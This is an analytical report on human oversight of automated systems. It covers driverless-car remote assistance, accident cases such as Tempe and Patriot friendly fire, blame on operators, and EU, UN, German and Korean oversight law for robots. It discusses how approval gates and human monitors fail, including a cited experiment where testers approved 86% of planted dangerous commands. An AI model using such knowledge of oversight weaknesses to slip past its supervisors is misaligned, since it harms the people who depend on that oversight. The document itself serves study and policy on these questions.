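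The figures that companies do publish can be hard to interpret. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in early 2026. This supports its claim that the cars have become better at avoiding obstacles, but the percentages don't show how the total number of interactions changed. If the cars made 1,000 requests in each period, requests for help with obstacles fell from about 900 to 60, while all other requests rose from about 100 to 940.

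Waymo also declined to describe crashes or near misses in which remote assistance played a part. The Austin case became public because the school district reported it and the investigators had video. Remote assistants' wrong answers could easily go uncounted when there is no outside witness.

The letters describe precautions against fatigue but not their results. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Waymo scores its agents on accuracy and handling time, which could encourage them to hurry. None of the companies reports whether people approve more bad plans late in a shift.

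Senator Markey announced that he was preparing legislation when he published the report, so his office has its own interest in the matter. However, the report's findings about missing data are easy to check against the letters. Some of the numbers may also be out of date. Waymo served six cities in February, and by August it was deploying cars in 15, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

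Humanoid makers are often less clear about whether anyone is helping the robot at all. In October 2026, Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) set out to check ten promotional videos from six makers. Three, all from Figure, were labelled autonomous, one was partly labelled, five were unlabelled, and the site couldn't check the last, from 1X. Even a correct "autonomous" label wouldn't show whether someone was standing off camera with a stop button, or how often they had pressed it in earlier takes.

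## Accident investigations and the blame placed on human supervisors

The remote agent who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus was the person closest to the mistake. Older accidents show that someone in this position can take most of the blame even when designers and managers had more control over the outcome. Investigators' reports on these accidents are useful because they reconstruct what each person could see and do, sometimes to a tenth of a second.

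### Elish's argument

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator with limited control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish argues that automation moves control to software and to the people who design and manage it, while responsibility stays with the operator. An American rule has for decades made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot handles. Regulators certify the autopilot as a separate piece of software and consider it to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the takeover then goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard,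 so only the pilot is left to blame.

Elish studies public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, though she expects perceptions to influence official reports and court decisions. As a counterexample, she cites the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, while its display wrongly showed the technician that it had delivered no dose. News reports blamed the computer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. Elish thinks operators are more likely to be blamed right after a highly publicised accident.

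### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began at 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes couldn't replace the water because a maintenance worker had left a valve closed two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed its position.

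The operators had no gauge that directly measured the water level they needed to know, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing that the system had too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of the core melted.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots and the aircraft lost its automatic protection against stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although the remedy for a stall is to push it down. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, so the correct action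 seemed to cause the warning.

| People | What they knew or could have known | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Managers at Three Mile Island | The pipe had caused trouble for weeks | Shut the reactor down for repairs |
| Designers of its control room | Operators would have to infer the water level | Add a direct gauge |
| Operators | Many alarms and a misleading tank reading | Leave the emergency pumps running |
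| Airbus | The airspeed sensors could ice up | Replace them sooner |
| Designers of the Airbus controls | Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing | Link the two control sticks |
| Pilots of Flight 447 | The aircraft was stalling, according to an intermittent warning | Lower the nose |

News coverage focused on the operators and pilots. Two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error in a headline. The presidential commission later described systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without "human failures".

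Air France 447 fits the argument less well, because the pilots had more than four minutes to react and, Elish writes, enough information to do so. She defends them on the grounds that the two junior pilots lacked practice, having spent most of their flying hours watching automated systems instead of flying by hand. Airlines and regulators could have required more manual flying, but no pilot could make up for the missing practice during a stall.

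### The last six seconds in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the timeline of the crash.

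| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other" and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
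| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them.

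Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid hard braking for false alarms and to let the driver take over. But the alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact, not when the delay began, which was too late for the driver to help. Even the quickest group in the 1987 robot-arm pilot had an average reaction time of about 0.25 seconds.

The driver was supposed to watch the road without waiting for an alert. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting. It calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving a curve would have stopped the car in time. That estimate is cautious because it seems to subtract the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, although a braking car covers less ground in that time than one moving at constant speed. The stopping-distance formula gives a limit of about 2.6 seconds.

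Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been paying attention to the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no interaction.

The investigators also criticised Uber. About five months before the crash, the company had cut each car's crew from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. It had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely reviewed the video, and it had no dedicated safety manager. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic braking to avoid radar interference. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

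Of the 19 findings in the NTSB's report, 11 concern Uber's design or management and two concern the driver's attention. The statement of probable cause still begins with the driver and her phone, and lists Uber's failings as contributing factors. The NTSB says that it does not assign fault or blame, but someone who reads only the first sentence of that statement could easily think the NTSB blamed her.

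Elish quotes the Tempe police chief, who said within days that Uber was probably not at fault. According to Streetsblog (2019), prosecutors filed no criminal charges against the company or its officials, and Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. According to The Independent, she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, says the felony could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

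The same article questions whether anyone could reasonably respond instantly. This is a good objection to relying on the last-moment alert, but it doesn't excuse inattention in the seconds before the alert, when an attentive driver could already have acted.

### A veto and an approval gate on the Patriot

The Patriot is an American system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with air defence systems, describes its two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, which is an approval gate, the system fires only if a person authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it.

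US Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, and three crew members died.

The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, far longer than anyone had in Tempe. If they had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the aircraft changed course. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. A British minister's statement in Hansard (2004) lists contributory factors that the crew did not control, including the failure of the Tornado's identification signal, overly broad criteria for classifying missiles, and weak rules of engagement.

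The crew also had little reason to question the computer, because they had not been warned that it could mistake an aircraft for a missile. Such a warning might have helped them use the minute well. Tests had shown that the Patriot could misclassify targets, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that this information never reached operator training. The Army's own investigators criticised that training as "rote drills".

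After the Tornado incident, commanders kept the automatic mode, in which the system fires by default, but put the launchers on standby so that a person could review a target before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. The tactical director, the officer in charge of several units, ordered them to bring their launchers to "ready". He meant only to prepare, but because the units were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired and destroyed the F-18.

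Hawley writes that the officer either didn't know the units were in automatic mode or forgot what "ready" would do. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and the board's reasoning an example of hindsight bias. A household robot's "resume" button could mislead its owner in the same way if pressing it after a pause also approved the step the robot had been waiting to take.

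An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) advised crews to operate the Patriot manually. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also called for more operator control. More control makes sense against aircraft, but Hawley explains that shooting down a ballistic missile is too complex and too fast for a person to direct each step. Extra control would achieve little if crews kept trusting every classification. The harder problem is keeping them ready to question classifications during what the commander of the Army's air defence centre described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

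### How much blame did the operators deserve?

The Tempe crash is the hardest case for Elish's argument. She wrote before the NTSB's final report, when it was still unclear whether the driver, Vasquez, had been looking at her phone or the car's screen. The final report strengthens the case against both Vasquez and Uber. Vasquez broke a rule she had learned in training, and an attentive driver would have had time to act. Her negligence doesn't excuse Uber's, but only she faced criminal charges. Elish's account fits that outcome well, even if "limited control" understates what the driver could have done.

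Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines can't answer for what they do. Her evidence for misplaced blame is mostly selected headlines and quotations. These show that some early coverage singled out operators, but estimating how often this happens would require a systematic sample of accident reports.

Responsibility can also make people more careful, as Helander and Karwan's model predicts when the stakes rise. But Uber already treated phone use while driving as grounds for dismissal, and its occasional video checks still caught 18 drivers breaking the rule in less than a year. It dismissed nine of them. The threat of dismissal might have deterred more drivers if they had expected someone to check. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds, and it put a second person back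 in the car.

Punishing an inattentive supervisor doesn't remove the cause of the inattention. The NTSB cites research showing that people become worse at noticing a system's failures when it rarely fails, an effect the NTSB calls automation complacency. An employer who knows this and still relies on one person's vigilance shares responsibility for the lapse.

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, offers a way to divide that responsibility. He argues that automated cars and weapons pursue goals within rules while people start them, supervise them and can stop them. In his view, the harm therefore comes from a collaboration in which people are in charge, so he disagrees with philosophers who fear that nobody will be responsible for it.

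People who choose to use a machine they know is unpredictable are still responsible for the harm it causes. Nyholm gives the example of a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm. Someone who knows this and uses it anyway is responsible for the harm, although they couldn't have predicted it. The same would apply to a company that puts a robot in a kitchen knowing that its model sometimes makes it move unsafely.

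Nyholm contrasts how two companies assigned responsibility after crashes in 2016. When a Google car hit a bus, Google accepted some responsibility and promised to update the software. After a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible", but also promised better sensors. That promise suggests that Tesla had some control that the driver lacked, because only Tesla could change how the car detected a truck. In Tempe, the driver was supposed to supervise the car and Uber was supposed to supervise both, so the driver and Uber both remained responsible.

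Nyholm also discusses John Danaher's idea of a retribution gap. People want to punish someone for a death, but a robot is not a suitable target, and perhaps no person is fully responsible for what it did. Danaher worries that there will be nobody appropriate to punish. Elish's cases suggest that the public may instead want to punish whoever was closest to the controls.

### Successes that nobody investigates

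Accident reports can't show how often human oversight works, because investigators study only the cases in which it failed. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and safety drivers said they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Some drivers may have braked in time to prevent a crash, but prevented crashes seldom lead to public reports.

The Patriot's friendly-fire rate depends heavily on what the shootdowns are compared with. Two of the 11 targets that US units fired on were friendly, or 18%, which is the rate that matters to a crew about to fire. A pilot about to take off would care more about the risk per flight. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down roughly one aircraft per 20,000 flights. Neither figure shows how often a crew looked at a doubtful target and correctly held fire.

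Accident cases are better suited to identifying what a supervisor lacked. One well-documented failure is enough to show that a reactor operator couldn't see the water level, or that an officer's order didn't mean what he thought it did.

### Four conditions for real oversight

The cases suggest that a supervisor has real oversight only with enough time, the right information, authority over the machine and a workable alternative. The supervisor needs time to notice the problem, understand it and wait for the machine to respond. The information has to show what is dangerous, how the machine tends to fail and what the supervisor's command will do. Authority means that the supervisor's commands take effect and that nobody punishes them for using that authority in good faith. A workable alternative is a safer action that the person or machine can carry out.

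| Supervisor | Time | Information | Authority | Workable alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators at Three Mile Island | Hours in all | Misleading water level | Over the pumps, but not over maintenance | Leave the pumps on |
| Pilots of Flight 447 | Over four minutes | Stall warning that came and went | Yes, but the controls hid who was steering | Lower the nose |
| Safety driver in Tempe | Two to four seconds, if attentive | Clear view of the road, but a late alert | Yes | Brake or steer |
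| Patriot crew and the Tornado | About a minute | Wrong classification, and no warning about such errors | Yes | Wait, at some risk to themselves |
| Tactical director and the F-18 | Not stated | False track, and a mistaken idea of what "ready" would do | Yes | Keep the launchers on standby |

Missing information is the most common problem in the table, and more time would not necessarily have solved it. The Patriot crew had 60 seconds, but their display was misleading. A few seconds would have been enough for the safety driver if they had been looking at the road.

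The safety driver nominally met all four conditions, so they aren't enough by themselves. She had already driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Only someone still watching closely after many uneventful trips could have used the two to four seconds, so an employer should test how long people can stay that attentive before relying on them to do it.

If a condition is missing, the supervisor may still have done something wrong, but investigators should also ask who could have supplied it. At Three Mile Island, that points to the people who designed the control room. For the Tornado, it points to the people who knew about the misclassifications and didn't tell the crews.

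### A worker in charge of a humanoid

A care home might tell a worker to approve a humanoid robot's risky actions and press a stop button if anything else goes wrong. The home may call both duties human oversight, but they give the worker very different amounts of control.

| Condition | Approving the handover of a hot drink | Stopping a hand that moves towards a resident's face |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The robot can put the cup down and wait | 0.8 seconds, if the hand is 40 cm away and moves at 0.5 m/s |
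| Information | The worker needs to see the drink and the resident, and to know if the resident can hold a cup | The movement may look like an ordinary reach until the last moment |
| Authority | A "no" has to halt the layers that drive the arm, not only the next goal | The button has to bypass the language model |
| Workable alternative | Leave the cup on the table, or have the worker hand it over | Stop the arm while the robot keeps its balance |

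Approving a robot's actions can be real oversight. If a worker knows that a resident's hands shake and still approves a full cup of boiling tea, it is fair to hold her partly responsible if the resident is burned. If the prompt says only "Continue?", most of the responsibility belongs to the people who designed it. She also shouldn't be held responsible for how hard the robot grips the cup, because an approval screen is unlikely to show her that.

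The second duty is mostly nominal at that speed. People in the Japanese pendant experiment took an average of 0.53 seconds to let go of a button, and slow reactions took 1.42 seconds. A worker who is also helping another resident would probably need longer, and the arm needs time to brake as well. If the manufacturer limited the hand to 0.1 m/s near people's faces, the worker would have four seconds, which could be enough if she were watching. Whoever sets the speed limit therefore decides whether her stop button is useful, and should share responsibility if it isn't.

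The workable alternative also needs testing in advance, because a stop that cuts all power could drop the robot onto the resident.

After an accident, investigators would need to know what the worker could see at each moment, when the robot signalled for help and when she responded. Uber's records showed the company's braking delay and contradicted the driver's account of what she was looking at. A care home should insist on similar records before it puts a worker in charge of the button. Without them, investigators may have to weigh her memory against the manufacturer's explanation.

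## What the law requires of human oversight, compared with robot speeds

The care-home worker has two duties, approving the humanoid's risky actions and stopping its bad ones. A law on human oversight could require either, or only that a competent person supervises the robot. European Union law mostly requires supervision and a way to stop the machine. It rarely requires approval before a machine acts, and the EU's two main laws on oversight don't say how many seconds a person must have to respond. Legal texts are good evidence of what a manufacturer has to build, but not of whether the worker would press the button in time.

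### Article 14, clause by clause

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes many of its duties only on AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. The provider (the company that develops or sells the system) can build the means of oversight into the product or specify measures for the deployer, such as the care home, to carry out. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. *Article 14*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, gives the text with the amendments of July 2026.

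The people overseeing the system need five abilities, each "as appropriate and proportionate". These include understanding what the system can and can't do, and monitoring it well enough to notice when something is wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked this understanding. A robot's manufacturer would have to tell the care home about known weaknesses, such as a tendency to take the wrong cup.

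Article 14 also requires that human overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. This applies especially to systems that make recommendations for people to decide on, which is how an approval gate works. But the clause requires only awareness, so a provider might satisfy it with a warning in the manual. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 86% of the planted dangerous commands, and Article 14 sets no limit on that rate.

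The worker has to be able to interpret the system's output correctly. A worker can easily interpret a subtask such as "pick up the plate" but cannot interpret Helix 02's latent goals. The requirement takes account of the interpretation tools available, so a company whose robot produces nothing readable could argue that no such tools exist. A strict regulator could reply that the company chose that design.

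The fourth ability is to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The worker can refuse a task before it starts, and she can override a movement if she can take over the arm. She can reverse some outcomes, such as a cup placed on the wrong shelf, but she can't reverse an injury such as a burn.

Finally, she must be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The clause says how the robot must end up, not how soon. A humanoid that loses power and falls on a resident has halted, but not safely.

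Only one paragraph of Article 14 requires human confirmation before anyone acts. It covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, and requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately, with exceptions for uses such as law enforcement and border control. EU lawmakers could have written a similar requirement for robots but did not.

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The duty doesn't apply to a family, because under the Act someone who uses AI for personal purposes isn't a deployer.

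### Which robots count as high-risk

AI in a product is high-risk under the Act if it meets two conditions. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself. Those laws must also require an independent body to assess the product before it goes on sale.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, clarifies that the term "safety component" covers both AI whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property and AI whose failure would endanger them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of both. A camera system that stops a robot when it detects a person has a safety purpose. Software that times a lift's doors may exist only for efficiency, but it still counts as a safety component because a malfunction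 could injure someone.

By the same logic, a VLA that moves a robot arm near people would be a safety component even if its maker sells it only as a way to save housework. The Commission counts timing and latency errors as possible failures, so a robot that reacts correctly to an outdated image might also be failing. AI that supervises another safety component is itself a safety component, so the automatic monitors that replace human reviewers could also need human oversight.

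The second condition is harder for a robot's VLA to meet. The EU's machinery rules require an independent assessment of machine-learning systems that have "self-evolving behaviour" and ensure safety functions. A system that detects people may fit that description, but a VLA that only does chores may not, even though it moves the arm. Whether a model is "self-evolving" could also be disputed if its parameters no longer change after training.

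A home humanoid may not fall under the machinery rules, which exclude many electrical household appliances. In that case, a humanoid with Wi-Fi would come under the EU's radio equipment rules, but the Commission notes that manufacturers can assess the safety of such equipment themselves. A robot that works beside children could therefore fall outside the high-risk category. According to the draft guidelines, most smart appliances will probably fall outside it too, though smart door locks may be an exception.

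Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for a law firm, describe a second route into the high-risk category, through Annex III of the Act. The annex lists sensitive uses, including critical infrastructure, education and employment, but not tidying a kitchen. A surgical robot is a clearer case, because the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a high-risk safety component.

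### What the 2026 amendments changed

The amendments moved machinery to a part of Annex I where Article 14 doesn't apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it writes under powers granted by Parliament and the member states. Those rules must ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

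The European Union's list of provisions that the new rules must reflect includes Article 14 but not Article 26. Unless the Commission goes beyond that list, a care home whose humanoid robot counts as machinery would have no duty under AI law to choose a competent supervisor. General workplace-safety law would still require the home to train staff to use the equipment.

| Date | What starts to apply |
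|---|---|
| January 20, 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, in place of a directive from 2006 |
| December 2, 2027 | Article 14, for the uses listed in Annex III |
| August 2, 2028 | Article 14, for products such as surgical robots |
| August 2, 2028, at the latest | The equivalent requirements for machinery |

In December 2026, no robot has to comply with Article 14 yet. The Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, according to an official correction listed by IBF Solutions, though many summaries still give January 14. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) also gives January 20 and adds that the effect of the amendments will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

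If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start, it can keep selling that design without meeting them until it changes the design significantly. A private clinic could therefore buy a new surgical robot in 2031 that never had to comply with Article 14. Developers often retrain the models that control robots, so much could depend on whether a new version of the model counts as a significant change.

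### The supervisor in the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) describes a supervisor's job more precisely than the AI Act does. It defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery that can ensure all its essential safety functions "without permanent interaction of an operator". A humanoid that walks between workplaces would probably fit this definition, but an arm bolted to a table would not.

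Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets a supervisor receive information and give a few orders from a distance: stop, start, or move to a safe position. These orders may work only while the supervisor can see the machine and its surroundings, directly or by camera, and while the machine's protective devices are working. The machine must alert the supervisor to present or impending dangers that need a person to intervene. It must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

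The Regulation calls this surveillance "non permanent", so the supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time. That resembles Waymo's arrangement, but the supervisor's powers are narrower. On a strict reading, the supervisor couldn't suggest a path, as Waymo's agents do, or choose between two bowls for a robot. The power to start could still serve as an approval gate if the robot halted before lighting a stove and waited for the order to continue.

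The machine's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor gives the order. Depending on the risks, the machine must work inside a protected zone, detect people, pets and other obstacles nearby, or both. A care home can't fence off its residents, so its humanoid would need detectors that respond fast enough for its speed. The supervisor would handle only decisions that can wait.

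The Regulation also provides for limits that people set in advance. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions during its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change them in a way that could create a hazard. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space. Staying within a defined task may be the hardest of these requirements to meet for a robot that takes on new chores from spoken instructions.

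Different provisions cover remote operators, such as the people who drive 1X's NEO. Remote-controlled machinery must stop automatically if the driver loses control or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. The text does not set the length of that time. If NEO counts as machinery, it would have to stop after losing its connection, even if nobody had noticed the loss.

### Emergency stops, and robots that fall over

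Most machines need an emergency stop. It must end the danger as quickly as possible without creating new risks and, where necessary, trigger protective movements. Under the Machinery Regulation, emergency stops are "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". A manufacturer can leave out the emergency stop if it wouldn't reduce the risk, for instance because it wouldn't shorten the stopping time.

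Releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine, only permit a restart. If one control can trigger several actions, the machine must show which one it will perform and, where necessary, ask for confirmation. Both rules address the kind of ambiguity that led to the loss of the F-18. Under these rules, a humanoid robot would have to show whether pressing "resume" also approves handing over a hot drink.

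ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, also requires an emergency stop. Engineers divide stops into three categories. Category 0 cuts the power at once, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, and category 2 stops the machine but leaves the power on. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so it ends with the motors unpowered. This suits an arm with brakes on its joints, but a humanoid can fall over when it loses power.

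The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to pay particular attention to power failures, during which no moving part of the machine, and nothing it is holding, may fall. A humanoid carrying a tray of glasses could hardly meet that requirement without backup power and time to crouch. ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for balancing robots, is still a draft.

ISO 10218 also includes a form of human consent that works at machine speed. A technician who programs an arm at close range holds a three-position switch in the middle position. The arm stops if the technician lets go or squeezes hard, which people tend to do when startled. In this mode, the arm may move no faster than 25 cm a second. At that speed, it would travel about 13 cm before braking if the technician had the average reaction time from the Japanese pendant experiment. The switch requires one person's full attention for each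 robot, so it is practical for programming but not for a day of housework.

### Ten seconds to take the wheel

UN Regulation 157 specifies how long a human has to respond. It covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself on a motorway while the driver stays available to take over. When the car needs the driver, it issues a transition demand, and the warning must intensify after four seconds at the latest. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. The car may begin the manoeuvre immediately only if there is a severe failure.

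At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now allows, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. Giving the driver ten seconds to take over is safe only because the software must keep driving until they do. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or steer without waiting for the driver. Uber's test car in Tempe did nearly the opposite when it delayed braking for a second.

A similar rule for a humanoid would require it to continue safely for ten seconds after asking for help, about the time taken by two and a half actions in Figure's dishwasher run. A robot could do that if it were able to finish its step and set down the cup, but not if it asked for help because a glass was already slipping.

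German law goes further and requires a person to approve certain manoeuvres before the car makes them. Since 2021, every driverless car there has needed a technical supervisor, who can give this approval remotely and switch off the automated driving. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the car could pass it only by crossing a solid line. The car must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must refuse. The law sets no time limit for approval and doesn't need one, because the car is standing still.

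Since July 2026, California has required companies to direct their driverless cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of receiving an emergency official's order to clear it. This limits the company's response time but doesn't guarantee that a person considers each car, because software can pass on the order.

### South Korea's general duty

Since January 22, 2026, South Korea's AI Basic Act has required companies that offer "high-impact" AI to arrange for people to manage and supervise it. The law's list of high-impact fields includes medical devices and transport but not household chores. The law doesn't require a person to approve individual actions, and it sets no response time. The government has said it won't impose fines for at least the first year. A robot company could meet much of this duty by naming responsible staff and keeping records, without changing how its robots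 move.

| Rule | Human act required | Time allowed | Layer where a robot could meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14: understand, monitor and interpret | Competent supervision | Not stated | Planner, if its steps are readable |
| AI Act, Article 14: disregard, override or reverse | Refusal or correction | Not stated | Planner before the motion, or remote control during it |
| AI Act, Article 14: interrupt | Stop | Not stated | A stop path that bypasses the model |
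| AI Act, Article 14: biometric matches | Approval by two people | As long as they need | None, because it doesn't concern motion |
| Machinery Regulation: supervisory function | Stop, start or make safe | Not stated | Planner for starting, a separate path for stopping |
| Machinery Regulation and ISO 10218: emergency stop | Stop | No limit for the person | Motor power and brakes |
| UN Regulation 157 | Take over the driving | Normally at least 10 seconds | The whole driving task, with software in charge until then |
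| German law on driverless cars | Approve certain manoeuvres, switch off | No number of seconds | Planner, while the vehicle stands still |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | General supervision | Not stated | Mostly the company's organisation |

None of these rules asks a person to review joint targets or motor commands.

### Can a fast robot comply with Article 14?

On a strict reading, human oversight of a robot that receives joint targets at 200 Hz cannot satisfy Article 14. The article requires effective oversight during use and the power to override the system's output. If every set of joint targets is an output, a person would have 5 milliseconds to override each one. The article's stated aim also supports a strict reading, because oversight is supposed to prevent or minimise risks, and stopping the robot after it has injured someone does neither.

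However, if the Act required a chance to override every output before it took effect, it would outlaw even some safety devices. The Commission's example of a safety component is a camera system that stops a robot when it detects a person, which is useful because it acts before anyone could review its decision. The Act also calls for oversight measures in proportion to the system's autonomy and context, and requires prior confirmation only for biometric matches.

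A more convenient reading for manufacturers is that a stop button and preset limits are enough. Article 14 lets providers build oversight measures into the product, and the Machinery Regulation relies heavily on fixed limits. A manufacturer could argue that people exercised judgement when they chose the maximum speed and grip force.

That argument leaves out most of Article 14. A stop button doesn't help the worker understand the robot's weaknesses or interpret its plan. Speed and force limits operate without her, whereas the article concerns what people can do while the robot is in use, particularly about risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A limit contributes to oversight mainly when it gives someone time to act. The stop button could count as effective if the robot's hand moves slowly enough near a resident's face to give the worker four seconds to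 react, but that would be hard to defend if she had only 0.8 seconds.

The most defensible reading lies between these two. A fast robot can comply if people control its tasks and can follow its steps, if stopping it leaves it in a safe state, and if automatic limits handle whatever happens too fast for people. A humanoid, for example, would probably not comply at any control rate if it showed its supervisor nothing readable and fell over when stopped.

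### Who will settle the question

No court ruling or official guidance has yet confirmed any of these readings for robots. The European Commission (2026) says in the general part of its draft guidelines that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The May drafts cover which systems are high-risk, not how to oversee them, and still treat machinery under the old arrangement. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that more guidelines would follow, and the amended Act directs the Commission to write some on the requirements that include Article 14.

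Technical standards may matter more to manufacturers. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the full set. Until a standard on oversight appears, each company has to make its own case that its stop button and screens are good enough.

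Lawyers disagree about whether the Act requires too much or too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers its requirements for high-risk systems excessive and the 2026 amendments mostly cosmetic, because they gave more time without fixing the problem. For robots, the move to the Machinery Regulation does change which law applies, but the resulting oversight duties have not been written yet. An expert in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* has the opposite worry, that companies will assume a human overseer solves everything and stop worrying about the AI.

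*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the same abilities for overseers as Article 14, including understanding the system, remaining aware of automation bias and stopping the system safely. An inspector can quickly check that a robot has a stop button, but finding out whether a care worker can use it in time would take an experiment with care workers who are also helping other residents. Article 14 doesn't expressly require such an experiment.
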